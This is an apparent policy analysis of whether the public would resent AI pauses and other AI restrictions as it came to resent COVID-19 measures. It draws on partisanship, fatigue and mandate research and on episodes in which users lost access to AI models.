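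A conditional pause would set the rules before anything stopped. Companies could continue until a model showed signs of a specified danger, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and would then have to halt. More people can probably accept this than a broad halt, because it doesn't require anyone to give up something they are already doing. But it lacks some of the caution that makes a broad halt attractive, because it works only if the tests find the danger in time.

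The people who expect a backlash and those who expect tolerance disagree on six main points:

1. Whether Americans turned against pandemic restrictions because of the burden itself or because party leaders told them to.
2. Whether restrictions on AI would resemble the pandemic measures that people came to resent most.
3. Whether people remember the pandemic restrictions as a mistake, and whether governments gave up the powers they had used.
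4. Whether people who lost trust in health experts also distrust AI researchers, or direct their distrust at AI companies.
5. Whether support for slowing AI survives once people hear what it would cost them.
6. Whether Republicans and Democrats will divide over AI restrictions as they did over COVID-19.

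## How opposition to COVID-19 restrictions became partisan

If the burden of the restrictions turned Americans against them, the people who lost most should have turned first, whichever party they supported. If party leaders caused the opposition, Republicans and Democrats with similar losses should have reacted differently, and opposition should have been weaker in countries where party leaders agreed with each other. Researchers tested both ideas during the pandemic, but they measured behavior more often than opinions of the rules, and low compliance is only indirect evidence of resentment.

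### Agreement in March 2020, division by May

In late March 2020, about nine in ten Americans thought it necessary to close schools, and about seven in ten thought it necessary to close most businesses. Majorities in both parties supported each measure, though Democrats were more likely to support closing businesses. The parties mostly agreed about closures for a few weeks, even though they already disagreed about Donald Trump's response to the pandemic. According to *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage*, 83% of Republicans but only 18% of Democrats rated his response as good or excellent.

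Even then the agreement was incomplete. Political scientists Shana Gadarian, Sara Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 adults between March 20 and 23, as the first lockdowns began. In *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages*, they report that Republicans and Democrats already differed in the policies they wanted and in habits such as hand-washing. Age, place and other personal circumstances did not explain these differences.

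In a much larger survey, the main split between the parties appeared in April. The political scientist Joshua Clinton and his colleagues surveyed more than a million adults in 2020. In the first month, Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried and equally committed to going out less, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers discover strong correlation between partisanship and social mobility* (2020). In April, worry began to fall among Republicans but not among Democrats. By September, Republicans were taking part in nearly twice as many social activities a day as Democrats. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because partisan differences can appear on many questions and still be small.

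Politicians were already discussing the virus in different ways. Green and colleagues (2020) found that in tweets about it, Democrats in Congress more often mentioned threats to public health and to American workers, while Republicans more often mentioned China, businesses and reopening the economy. According to *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information*, the researchers could identify the author's party from a tweet's content 76% of the time. But these were partly differences of emphasis, and a Republican who wrote about struggling businesses was not necessarily telling anyone to ignore the virus.

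On March 24 Trump said he hoped to have the country open by Easter, less than three weeks away. Protests against the stay-at-home orders followed in April. One of the first was in Ohio, where a Republican governor had issued the order. On April 15 thousands of people drove to Michigan's capital for a protest organised by conservative activists. Two days later Trump posted "LIBERATE MICHIGAN!" and similar messages about Minnesota and Virginia. All three states had Democratic governors. The protests had already begun, but the posts gave the protesters the backing of their party's leader. It is harder to tell how much his earlier remarks had encouraged them.

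By early May, 92% of Democrats but 35% of Republicans opposed reopening the economy immediately, according to a poll cited in *Political Identity Over Personal Impact*. In another poll that month, 97% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were significantly worried about the virus. Some of the gap over reopening comes from the wording of the question, since a person could think the closures were right in March and still want them to end in May. But far fewer Democrats wanted them to end in May, even though Democratic areas had usually closed earlier.

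### Masks, schools and vaccines

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended cloth masks on April 3, 2020. Trump said the same day that he probably wouldn't wear one. *When can individual partisanship be tempered?* (Canes-Wrone, Rothwell and Makridis, 2026) uses a Gallup panel that surveyed 54,216 adults between March 2020 and September 2021, most of them more than once. Before March 2021, the share of Democrats who had recently worn a mask was between 14 and 29 percentage points higher than the share of Republicans. By summer 2021, the gap was between 42 and 50 points.

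The partisan gap in mask-wearing grew most after vaccines had made the virus less dangerous. Over the same months, the gap in social isolation shrank from more than 30 points to less than half that, because Democrats stopped isolating. Canes-Wrone and colleagues explain the contrast by how burdensome each behaviour is and whether other people can see it. Isolation is burdensome and mostly invisible, so people of either party had little reason to continue once the danger fell. Wearing a mask is easy and visible, so Democrats could keep doing it, and Republicans could refuse, partly to show which side they were on. If burden alone had divided the parties, they should have differed less over masks than over isolation.

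Republicans were less united on mask rules than Democrats were. *How Social Media Comments Inform the Promotion of Mask-Wearing* reports that in a Montana poll before the November 2020 election, 51% of Republicans opposed a statewide mask requirement, while 95% of Democrats supported it.

The dispute over schools began in July 2020, when Trump demanded that they open in the autumn and many Democratic officials and teachers' unions objected. Districts in Republican areas were then more likely to teach in person than those in Democratic areas, even where infection rates were similar. Two years into the pandemic, majorities in both parties said the country had given too little priority to schoolchildren's needs, though the Republican majority was larger (Pew Research Center, 2025). Many Democrats had come to share a complaint that Republican leaders made first, probably less because of Trump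 than because parents in both parties had spent months supervising lessons at home.

Partisan differences over vaccines are the hardest to explain by party cues. *Partisan Differences in Legislators' Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter* analyses 14,519 tweets by state and federal legislators between February and December 2020. Republican legislators were more likely to praise the development of a vaccine in "record time" and the success of Operation Warp Speed, the Trump administration's vaccine programme. Yet by autumn 2021, about nine in ten Democrats among the public had received at least one dose, compared with about six in ten Republicans.

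Later cues from politicians may explain some of this. By then Biden was promoting the vaccines and announcing mandates, which Republican governors were fighting in court. But Trump still wanted credit for the vaccines. When he recommended them at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of the crowd booed. Even with unusually loyal supporters, Trump could not easily talk them out of suspicions that he and other Republicans had encouraged for more than a year.

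### How far behaviour differed

Surveys rely on people to report their own behaviour honestly. Phone records avoid that problem, but researchers can usually match them only to how a county voted, not to how the phone's owner did. Axios' *Partisanship is a public health threat* (2020) describes a study that tracked about 15 million people a day between March 9 and May 29, 2020. Movement and visits to non-essential services fell by 24% in counties that had voted for Trump in 2016 and by 38% in counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for case counts, population density, income, race and age.

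Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020), in *Polarization and Public Health*, used records from about 45 million devices to count visits to shops, restaurants, hospitals and other places between late January and mid-July. They compared counties where Trump had won about 41% of the vote with counties where he had won about 81%. In the week of April 6, when Americans went out least, visits were 11.5% higher in the more Republican counties, after adjustment for local conditions. The gap was widest in the week of May 11, at 15.2%.

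These percentages can make the parties sound further apart than they were, because strongly Democratic and strongly Republican counties both cut their visits sharply. In the week of April 6, visits across the country were 64% below their late January level. If a strongly Democratic county had gone from 100 visits to 36, an otherwise similar but strongly Republican county would have gone to about 40. Allcott and colleagues calculate that the party gap equalled 6.5% of the total fall in visits that week and 15% of the fall in mid-May.

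Their survey of 2,000 adults, from April 4 to 7, found similarly modest differences in behaviour. Strong Democrats said they had reduced contact with others by about 72%, and strong Republicans by about 68%. Their beliefs differed more. Strong Democrats put the chance of catching the virus without any social distancing at about 61% on average, and strong Republicans at about 50%. Strong Democrats also predicted about 231,000 new cases that month, and strong Republicans about 174,000.

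People sometimes give answers that flatter their party without believing them. To test for this, the researchers offered about half the participants a chance to win money for accurately predicting new cases. The offer did not shrink the partisan gap in predictions, although payment did reduce the gap on an openly political question. Republicans apparently did think the virus was less dangerous and were not merely expressing support for Trump. If so, leaders could have weakened support for restrictions without criticising them, by persuading people that there was less to fear.

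### Governors and the president

In *Political partisanship influences behavioral responses to governors' recommendations for COVID-19 prevention*, Grossman, Kim and colleagues (2020) found that Republicans did not listen most to Republican governors, though they should have if voters simply followed politicians from their own party. They identified the day in March 2020 when each governor first urged people on Twitter to stay home. They used phone records from 3,100 counties to compare how time spent at home changed after the recommendation with the trend in places where the governor had not yet made one.

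A recommendation to stay home increased the time that the typical phone spent at home by about 10 minutes a day, roughly as much as a later stay-at-home order added. The increase was about 21 minutes in counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton and 10 minutes in counties that had voted for Trump. The percentage increases were closer, at 4.1% and 3.1% respectively.

Most of the difference between Democratic and Republican counties came from states with Republican governors. When a Republican governor asked people to stay home, time at home rose by about 29 minutes in the typical Democratic county but by only about 4 minutes in the typical Republican one. Under Democratic governors, Republican and Democratic counties responded about equally. Grossman and colleagues suggest that a warning is especially credible to the other party when it goes against the speaker's own party line. Republican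 voters were also getting conflicting messages, since Trump and much of the conservative media were still playing down the danger in early March. Republican governors had little success countering that message in strongly conservative areas.

Republican governors also acted later. By March 21, sixteen Democratic governors but only four Republican ones had used social media to tell people to stay home. Republican voters therefore had less reason to see staying home as something Republicans did.

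In *Partisanship, Trumpism, and Health Behavior in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky tried to separate three explanations that usually go together. People might have followed their party, acted on conservative or liberal principles, or followed Trump. They surveyed the same 3,000 people up to six times between March 2020 and March 2021, asking about nine kinds of behaviour, including avoiding gatherings and wearing masks. The party gap in these behaviours grew fastest over the first three rounds, then stayed roughly constant into the first months of Biden's presidency.

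After the researchers controlled for ideology and how people intended to vote in the 2020 presidential election, Republicans and Democrats no longer differed on any of the nine kinds of behaviour. Trump's supporters still differed substantially from his opponents on nearly all of them. The researchers had recorded voting intentions in March 2020, before anyone had spent months under restrictions, so long experience of the restrictions cannot have created the support for Trump that predicted people's behaviour a year later.

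These results don't prove that Trump's words changed what people did. Gadarian and colleagues call them correlations and say they cannot tell whether party loyalty leads people to support Trump or the reverse. Distrust of experts could also lead someone both to support Trump and to refuse a mask, regardless of what he said. It is also hard to separate Republicans from Trump supporters, because 706 of the 775 Republicans in the first survey intended to vote for him. Only 69 did not, so the comparison relies more on the 1,049 people outside both parties, who were split fairly evenly between Trump, the Democratic candidate and neither.

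### Countries whose leaders agreed

Canadian politicians did not quarrel over the virus in the spring of 2020, even though Canada had similar restrictions, its own Conservative party and easy access to American media. Merkley and colleagues (2020), in *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, read all 1,260 tweets mentioning COVID-19 that members of Parliament from the three largest national parties posted between January 1 and March 28. Members of all three parties stressed social distancing and hygiene about equally. No tweet called concern about the virus exaggerated or spread misinformation about it.

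Canadian voters did not divide along party lines either. Conservative supporters took the virus about as seriously as other Canadians and were about as likely to keep their distance. *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information* cites three studies to support the view that party affected attitudes to the virus in the United States but not in Canada. A preference for small government therefore did not automatically make conservatives resist restrictions, at least in the first weeks. Canada differs from the United States in other ways, such as having public health insurance, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of agreement among Canadian leaders.

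Damien Bol and colleagues (2021) could make a closer comparison because a survey was already under way in Western Europe when several countries locked down in March 2020. They compared people who answered just before their country's lockdown began with people who answered just after. The second group trusted the government more, was more satisfied with democracy and was more likely to say it would vote for the party of the prime minister or president. But some of this increase in support may have been a reaction to the worsening epidemic rather than the lockdown, and a survey from the first weeks cannot show what people would think after a year.

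Opposition eventually emerged even where political leaders had agreed on restrictions. In early 2022, truckers and their supporters occupied central Ottawa for about three weeks to protest against vaccine mandates and other restrictions. By then, some Conservative politicians supported them. Like the Michigan protest, the occupation drew on existing discontent and gained strength from politicians' support. People also protested against COVID-19 rules in several European countries whose main parties had supported lockdowns.

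The United States was more politically divided over its government's handling of the outbreak than any other country, according to the Pew Research Center's review of the first year. This may be because Americans are unusually ready to follow their party on any subject, or because their politicians gave them unusually conflicting advice. An experiment in seven countries helps distinguish between these explanations.

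### The same lockdown with different sponsors

*Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues) surveyed 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States in August 2020. Each person read one of two plans. One aimed mainly to keep case numbers down, with severe restrictions and an 18-month lockdown. The other put more weight on economic recovery, with fewer restrictions and a six-month lockdown.

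The researchers then randomly attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts including the World Health Organization. People rated the plan from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support). Because each person read about a randomly assigned sponsor, a difference in ratings between the groups could not come from their jobs, health or local infection rates.

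| Who proposed the plan | Average support among people who identified with a side |
|---|---|
| Politicians from their own side | 1.00 |
| Nonpartisan experts | 0.99 |
| Liberal and conservative politicians together | 0.93 |
| Politicians from the other side | 0.66 |

Both liberals and conservatives liked a plan less when the other side proposed it. Plans backed by their own side got no more support than plans backed by experts, so most of the effect seems to have been a penalty for plans from the other side. We can't be sure, because every plan that participants read had a sponsor. The penalty was only about a third of a point on a scale from −3 to +3, and average support stayed positive whoever proposed the plan.

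Americans were not significantly more responsive to the sponsor than people elsewhere. The effect was larger in Sweden and Italy and almost absent in the United Kingdom. If Americans respond to party cues much as other people do, the sharper division in the United States probably comes more from the cues themselves. Most Canadians never had to choose between their party and the restrictions in 2020, but Republicans often did.

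The penalty for a plan from the other party can also be much larger. In late October and November 2020, Flores and colleagues asked 2,463 Americans about plans for distributing vaccines among countries. Democrats rated a plan 1.13 on average when it came from Joe Biden and other Democrats, but −0.15 when it came from Trump and other Republicans. Republicans rated a plan from their own side 1.36 and one from the Democrats −0.05. The sponsor's name may have mattered more because a presidential election was taking place and most people had probably thought little about the subject before.

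The first experiment is also hard to reconcile with the argument that the burden of restrictions caused the opposition. People preferred the plan with the longer and stricter lockdown, which averaged 1.26, to the lighter one, which averaged 0.49. It is easier to support an 18-month lockdown in a survey than to live through one, and many people may have cared more about a plan's stated aim than its length. But they had not yet turned against restrictions in general, even though many of them had lived under restrictions for months by August 2020.

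According to Canes-Wrone and colleagues, however, an earlier study by Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky suggested that endorsements from party politicians did not significantly change attitudes to COVID-19 policies. Together with the small penalty in the seven-country experiment, this makes it doubtful that a single endorsement changes many minds. During the pandemic, people heard cues from many politicians and broadcasters over many months, which no experiment reproduced.

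### Infection rates, jobs and lost income

Republicans and Democrats tended to live in different places and do different work, which could have divided them over restrictions even without politicians' influence. The virus reached large Democratic cities first. A rural Republican in April 2020 might have seen closed shops but no COVID-19 patients, and reasonably concluded that the closures were unnecessary. People who could not work from home also had more to lose from staying home.

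Infection rates explain only some of the partisan gap in movement. Allcott and colleagues adjusted for local cases and deaths, population density, the share of older residents and whether the county had a stay-at-home order. They also compared counties within the same state, so that the gap would not simply reflect Republican governors' decisions. These and other adjustments considerably reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. With similar adjustments, there was no comparable gap over the same months in 2019, so it was not just an old difference in how often people went out.

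Joshua Clinton's team also compared people within states, and found little evidence that rising infections, hospital admissions or deaths made Republicans go out less. However, *Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens' mobility during the first period* (Barbalat and Franck, 2022) found that people in more Republican areas moved around less as deaths rose, but more as restrictions became stricter and as time went by. The drop in movement as deaths rose suggests that Republicans did respond to danger. The increases might reflect pandemic fatigue or a dislike of compulsion.

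A local outbreak is also a poor measure of one person's risk. In *A tale of two pandemics*, Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023) used phone records and 13,334 survey responses collected between April 2020 and February 2021, and found that the party gap persisted even among people at heightened risk of dying from COVID-19. Elderly Republicans and Democrats had much the same reason to be careful, so a difference in risk can hardly explain why they behaved differently.

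First-hand experience narrowed the partisan gap. In Nautilus' *Is COVID-19 becoming less polarizing?*, Sara Constantino, who studied public responses to the pandemic, says that Republicans and Democrats who had suffered greatly from COVID-19 had very similar levels of concern about it. The hardships she measured included harm to people's jobs, their own health, and the health of their family and friends. Party seems to have mattered most to people who had to rely on others to tell them how dangerous the virus was.

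Occupation is harder to rule out as an explanation. Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the mix of occupations in each county and found a party gap at weekends as well as on weekdays, so differences in who could work from home cannot fully explain the gap. Grossman and colleagues got much the same results after adjusting for the shares of people working in manufacturing, retail and services. But two counties with the same mix of jobs may still differ in who owns the businesses and who can afford to lose a month's income. Gadarian and colleagues followed a panel of individuals and adjusted for each person's income, education and unemployment, but not for occupation.

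The economic losses did not fall mainly on Republicans. Before the pandemic, Democrats were consistently more likely than Republicans to be employed. Employment fell sharply in both parties in March 2020, and afterwards Republicans moved slightly ahead, with 75.6% employed, against 74.7% of Democrats, according to the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company. The pandemic hit service businesses and large cities especially hard, and school closures forced many mothers, who were more likely than fathers to vote Democratic, out of work. If lost work alone produced opposition to the restrictions, Democrats should have opposed them at least as strongly as Republicans did.

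*Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* cites a study of 6,383 American adults in which party predicted support for restrictions better than losing a job or wages did. Because the study measured opinions of the rules, it is more relevant to resentment than records of people's movements are. The comparison leaves out non-financial burdens, such as missing a funeral or living alone for months.

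### How much party leaders can explain

The best evidence that messages changed behaviour outside an experiment comes from studies of the news media. Allcott and colleagues cite three studies in which people who were more exposed, more or less by chance, to news that played down the virus did less social distancing. Joshua Clinton's team also found that party affected movement most among people who followed the news most. Messages could make conservatives more careful too. In March 2020 the Conservative Political Action Conference made an announcement about self-quarantine after a possible exposure to the virus, and a study cited by Canes-Wrone and colleagues found that it affected movement more in conservative counties. Conservatives may have taken the announcement as a cue from people they trusted, or as news that the virus had reached people like them.

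Party leaders probably account for much of the difference between Republicans and Democrats, especially how quickly it grew in April and May 2020. Occupation, infection rates and lost income can't easily explain why the gap persisted among people in similar circumstances, or why Canadian conservatives did not behave like American ones. However, the direct effect of any one endorsement looks small, and nobody has measured how much of the opposition would have disappeared if Trump had consistently supported restrictions. Allcott and colleagues' figures of 6.5% and 15% describe the size of the party gap relative to the total fall in visits, not how much opposition leaders caused.

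Leaders' influence also can't explain discontent that crossed party lines or began before leaders encouraged it. Protesters challenged a Republican governor in Ohio, Canadians occupied Ottawa after a long period of broad agreement among politicians, and many Democrats came to think the restrictions had harmed schoolchildren too much. Voters also didn't judge a policy only by its sponsor. Canes-Wrone and colleagues found that the party gap in approval of a state's response became much smaller when a Republican governor imposed strict rules or a Democratic governor did not. Supporters of the other party gave the governor credit for doing what they wanted, which narrowed the gap.

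The burden of restrictions and the influence of political leaders probably combined to produce opposition. A restaurant owner who thought the virus was deadly could see a closure as painful but necessary. If a trusted politician convinced the owner that the virus was little worse than flu, the same closure would seem like a pointless loss. Precautions are particularly vulnerable to this because people who cannot observe the harm prevented must rely on someone else's estimate of it.

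The history of masks also weakens the argument that Americans would tolerate an AI pause because most of them would barely notice it. Masks were among the lightest burdens of the pandemic, yet they divided the parties more as the danger fell. This was partly because anyone could show their position on masks in public, and a pause on training would give most people no similar way to show theirs. But politicians could still make support for a pause a sign of party loyalty, even if few voters lost anything from it.

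## Which measures people came to resent, and how AI measures compare

Masks were a light burden but still divided Americans, so the size of the burden alone cannot explain why people resented some pandemic rules more than others. Resentment also depended on whether a rule was compulsory, how long it lasted, how unevenly its burden fell, and whether people blamed those who would not comply. Much of the best evidence comes from Germany and other European countries, where opinions of the rules depended less on party than in the United States.

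### Compulsion turned some willing people away

Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, surveyed 4,799 Germans in late April and early May 2020, during their first lockdown. She asked how willing they were to use a contact-tracing app, get vaccinated, limit their contacts, limit their travel and wear a mask. They answered twice for each measure, once assuming the government strongly recommended it and once assuming the government required it and checked compliance.

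Enforcement made almost no difference to average agreement for masks and travel, and it lowered agreement for the other three measures, especially the app. The share who fully agreed to use the app fell from 36% if it was voluntary to 18% if it was compulsory, and the share who did not agree at all rose from 22% to 41%. The answers seem to have been realistic. After Germany launched a voluntary app that June, downloads reached about 37% of compatible phones within six weeks.

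About half of the respondents gave the same answer whether a measure was voluntary or compulsory. Between 25% and 40%, depending on the measure, were control-averse, meaning that they agreed with it less when it was compulsory. But only 7% were control-averse about all five measures, so few people seem to have objected to compulsion in itself. People who distrusted the government were more control-averse. So were people who trusted their fellow citizens, perhaps because they took enforcement as a sign that the government did not trust citizens.

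Opposition to compulsion then grew. Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, surveyed 2,653 of the same people again in October and November 2020. Daily infections had risen 15-fold, but the share who fully supported compulsory vaccination had fallen from 44% to 28%. Support for voluntary vaccination hardly changed, so people had not simply become more suspicious of the vaccine. The German government had said throughout that vaccination would be voluntary, so many people turned against a mandate before anyone had imposed one.

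Some people who had turned against compulsory vaccination later dropped their opposition. Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, added a third survey round in May 2021 and followed the 2,018 people who had answered all three. Opposition to compulsory vaccination rose from 29% to 43%, then fell to 32%. In all three rounds, 16.5% opposed compulsory vaccination, while only 3.3% opposed voluntary vaccination. Three-quarters of that 16.5% had been willing to get vaccinated voluntarily in at least one round, so a recommendation might have persuaded most of the firmest opponents of the mandate.

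### Long restrictions wore people down

In a German experiment described in *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time*, people's acceptance of a lockdown depended mostly on how long it would last and little on how extensive it was. In the seven-country experiment by Flores and colleagues, people preferred an 18-month lockdown to a six-month one, but the plans also had different aims, so the German result is the better guide to the effect of duration.

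*Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 49,116 respondents in the United States and seven European countries between September 2020 and July 2021. It measured fatigue by asking people whether they felt able to keep up with the restrictions. Fatigue rose over time and with stricter rules, but fell when more people were dying. Fatigue also led to wider discontent, including support for protests and belief in conspiracies.

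Some respondents answered more than once, so the researchers could compare each person's answers over time. This rules out lasting differences between people, such as a lifelong distrust of government, as the explanation. Events that could cause both fatigue and discontent, such as losing a job, are harder to rule out.

The link with deaths means that people tire of a restriction sooner when it works, because they see less of the danger. An AI pause that prevented every serious incident would leave the public with no visible danger to renew its patience. But patience recovered when the danger became visible again, which counts against the idea that the public has a fixed stock of "pausing credit". Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research project, suggests in Aarhus University's *Pandemic fatigue fuelled political mistrust across Europe and the United States* that governments tighten and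 loosen restrictions as needed instead of keeping them constant.

The researchers also found that loneliness was especially likely to cause fatigue. A pause on AI training would not stop anyone from seeing friends or family, so people would have much less reason to tire of it.

### Unequal burdens and blame

Schmelz found that healthy Germans with a low risk of severe illness were more control-averse than people at high risk. The low-risk group had to accept restrictions mainly for the benefit of others. Many people will put up with that, but usually only if everyone else does too.

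In May 2020 British newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had driven about 260 miles from London with his family during the lockdown. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues, who were already surveying tens of thousands of people about the pandemic, found that confidence in the government then fell sharply in England but not in Scotland or Wales, where people were rating their own governments. People had learned that one of the men behind the rules did not seem to follow them, while the rules themselves had not become any stricter that week.

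Once vaccines were available, governments could write unequal treatment into the rules themselves. *A Global Index to Quantify Discrimination Resulting from COVID-19 Pandemic Response Policies*, whose authors oppose coercive vaccination, found that more than 75% of national jurisdictions had stricter rules for unvaccinated people at some point in 2021 or 2022.

Vaccination also gave people someone to blame. In four Western democracies, people whose burden grew during the pandemic's first year became less satisfied with their political system but no less willing to help each other, according to *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity*. The findings were different once vaccines were widely available. During the Omicron wave, Alexander Bor and colleagues ran experiments with 15,233 people, described in CIDRAP's *COVID-vaccinated disdain unvaccinated, multi-country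 surveys find*. In the largest, 10,740 people in 21 countries judged fictional individuals who differed in six ways, including vaccination status.

Vaccinated people were on average 13 percentage points more unhappy about a close relative marrying an unvaccinated person than a vaccinated one. The equivalent gap for an immigrant from the Middle East was five points. Unvaccinated people showed almost no such hostility toward vaccinated people. In a separate experiment with 1,448 Americans, vaccinated people were 28 points less likely to respect an unvaccinated person's freedom of movement and seven points less likely to respect their freedom of speech.

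The researchers think the vaccinated saw the unvaccinated as free riders on other people's cooperation. In Aarhus University's *The unvaccinated face discriminatory attitudes world-wide*, Petersen warns that moral condemnation may strengthen the feeling of exclusion that led many people to refuse the vaccine. The experiments did not test that warning, but interviews with unvaccinated Californians make it plausible. The title of the interview study, *If it wasn't forced upon me*, comes from a remark that continues, "I would have given it a second thought". Participants described public health messages and rules as discriminatory and stigmatizing, and spoke of conflicts with relatives and at work. However, they may have refused for other reasons and found this one afterwards, and a few interviews cannot show how many people would have changed their minds if they had not felt forced.

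### Why a mandate can work and still cause resentment

Compulsion did get more people vaccinated. In *COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Vaccine Uptake*, Karaivanov, Kim and colleagues (2021) studied rules that required proof of vaccination to enter public venues and non-essential businesses. Canadian provinces announced these rules at different times, so the researchers could compare each province with others that had not yet announced them. An announcement increased weekly first doses by more than 60%. Hitoshi Shigeoka, one of the researchers, said in a University of Tokyo press release that he was surprised how much of the effect came from the announcement alone.

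*The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* estimates that similar rules had raised the share of people with at least one dose by 13.0 percentage points in France, 9.7 in Italy and 6.2 in Germany by the end of 2021. These large effects are compatible with the German surveys, which asked whether people agreed with getting vaccinated, not whether they would obey. Someone who gets vaccinated to keep a job or eat in a restaurant adds to the uptake figures but may be angry about it for years.

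A rule can succeed and still annoy many people, as France's COVID certificates did. By the end of 2021, 78% of people in France had received a dose, including about 13% of the population who had done so because of the certificates. The other 22% were still unvaccinated. Many of these were young children, but the adults had lost easy access to cafés and long-distance trains. Both these adults and the people vaccinated because of the certificates had a reason to resent the rule. Protests against it drew more than 200,000 people on one Saturday in August 2021. Yet President Macron, who had introduced the rule and said he wanted to "piss off" the unvaccinated, won re-election the following April. Most French people had already been vaccinated, and the rule let them go back to restaurants.

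Austria went further and legally required adults to be vaccinated from February 2022. It soon suspended the law, partly because the Omicron variant was milder, and then withdrew it. *Determinants of COVID-19 vaccine fatigue* notes that society had become increasingly polarized over the mandate. An order to get vaccinated, even one that the government barely enforced, may have seemed harsher than a certificate that people could refuse if they stayed out of restaurants.

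### Rating the AI measures

The table compares the five kinds of AI measure with a vaccination mandate on the same four features. The ratings are judgements about how ordinary Americans would experience each measure, so they leave out developers, for whom almost all of the AI measures would be highly compulsory.

| Measure | Compulsion | Duration | Unequal burden | Moral blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
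| Vaccination mandate | High: people accept an injection or lose a job | Medium: an injection is quick, but boosters and checks recur | High: low-risk people gain least, and refusers lose most | High: others see refusers as free riders |
| Pause on training | Low: it binds a few developers | High: it may have no agreed end | Medium: investors and AI workers lose first | Low: the public has nothing to refuse |
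| Approval before release | Low: it binds developers | Medium: the law is permanent, but each delay may be short | Medium: some customers may get a model before their rivals | Low: officials judge models, not users |
| Limits on computing power | Low: home computers fall far below any likely limit | High: the limits must last as long as the danger | Medium: they may hurt new developers more than established ones | Low: hardly anyone could break them |
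| Data centre moratorium | Low: it binds builders | Medium: New York's lasts up to a year | High: one town may lose jobs while another keeps cheap power | Medium: neighbours can blame each other |
| Withdrawal of a model in use | High: users lose it whether they agree or not | Medium: it may be brief, but users cannot plan for it | High: people who rely on the model lose most | Medium: others may mock users who want it back |

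A pause on training and limits on computing power rate badly on duration, the main reason people rejected a lockdown in the German experiment. But duration probably matters much less when compulsion is low. People tired of lockdowns because they had to comply every day, whereas few people would have to do anything to comply with a pause. Adding up the ratings across a row would therefore exaggerate how much people would resent a pause.

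If cheaper training ever made the surveillance that Hodak fears necessary, both compulsion and blame could become as high as they were for vaccination.

### What an ordinary user would lose

In a hypothetical case, a self-employed bookkeeper uses an AI model to sort receipts and write to clients. It saves her four hours a week, and the next model would save her another half hour.

If the government pauses training before the next model exists, her work does not change. The next model could have saved her 26 hours over a year, but she never had those hours and can't count them. She may read about the pause in the news and even approve of it.

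Suppose the government lets training continue but withdraws her current model for three weeks. She switches to an older model that does three-quarters of the work, so she loses an hour a week. The total of three hours is much less than 26, but she would almost certainly resent it more. People usually mind losing something more than not gaining something of equal value, which psychologists call loss aversion. She would also know exactly when the loss began and who caused it.

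Her loss depends heavily on what else she can use. If the government shut down every comparable model for those three weeks, she would lose all 12 hours, and so would everyone else who worked the way she did. A power to withdraw one dangerous system is therefore much easier to defend than a power to shut down AI in general, though an emergency might require the broader power.

### When users lost a model

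Italy was an early test. On March 31, 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority was worried about privacy and the lack of age checks, not catastrophic risk. Within days Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the decision disproportionate. OpenAI made changes, and Italians regained access on April 28.

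The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers' output in Italy with output elsewhere in Europe, using records from GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. In their first analysis, of more than 8,000 users, Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, more Italians were using tools that get around internet blocks. In a later version of the study, with more than 36,000 users, less experienced programmers produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

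Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT fits the high rating for compulsion, since many people evaded it rather than accept it. But evasion also made the ban easier to tolerate, because someone who can get around a ban in ten minutes has little reason to protest against it. A government that feared a catastrophe could not allow so much evasion, so it would have to impose a heavier burden than Italians felt. People also depend on AI more now than they did then, when ChatGPT was four months old.

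The angriest known reaction to the loss of a model followed a company's decision rather than a government's. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. GPT-5 was better by most technical measures, but many users complained that it was colder, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

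A substitute that does the same work may not provide the same companionship, and the bookkeeper's hours do not measure that loss. Since loneliness was a major cause of pandemic fatigue, a government that withdrew a popular companion model might provoke a reaction closer to the one against lockdowns. Some people mocked GPT-4o's users for their attachment to it, so the table rates withdrawal as medium for blame.

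OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. This time it gave about two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that would still be several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse the decision. The notice and longer transition seem to have helped, although the most determined users were no happier.

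A US government order provided a more direct test in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for everyone. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that American customers lost access too.

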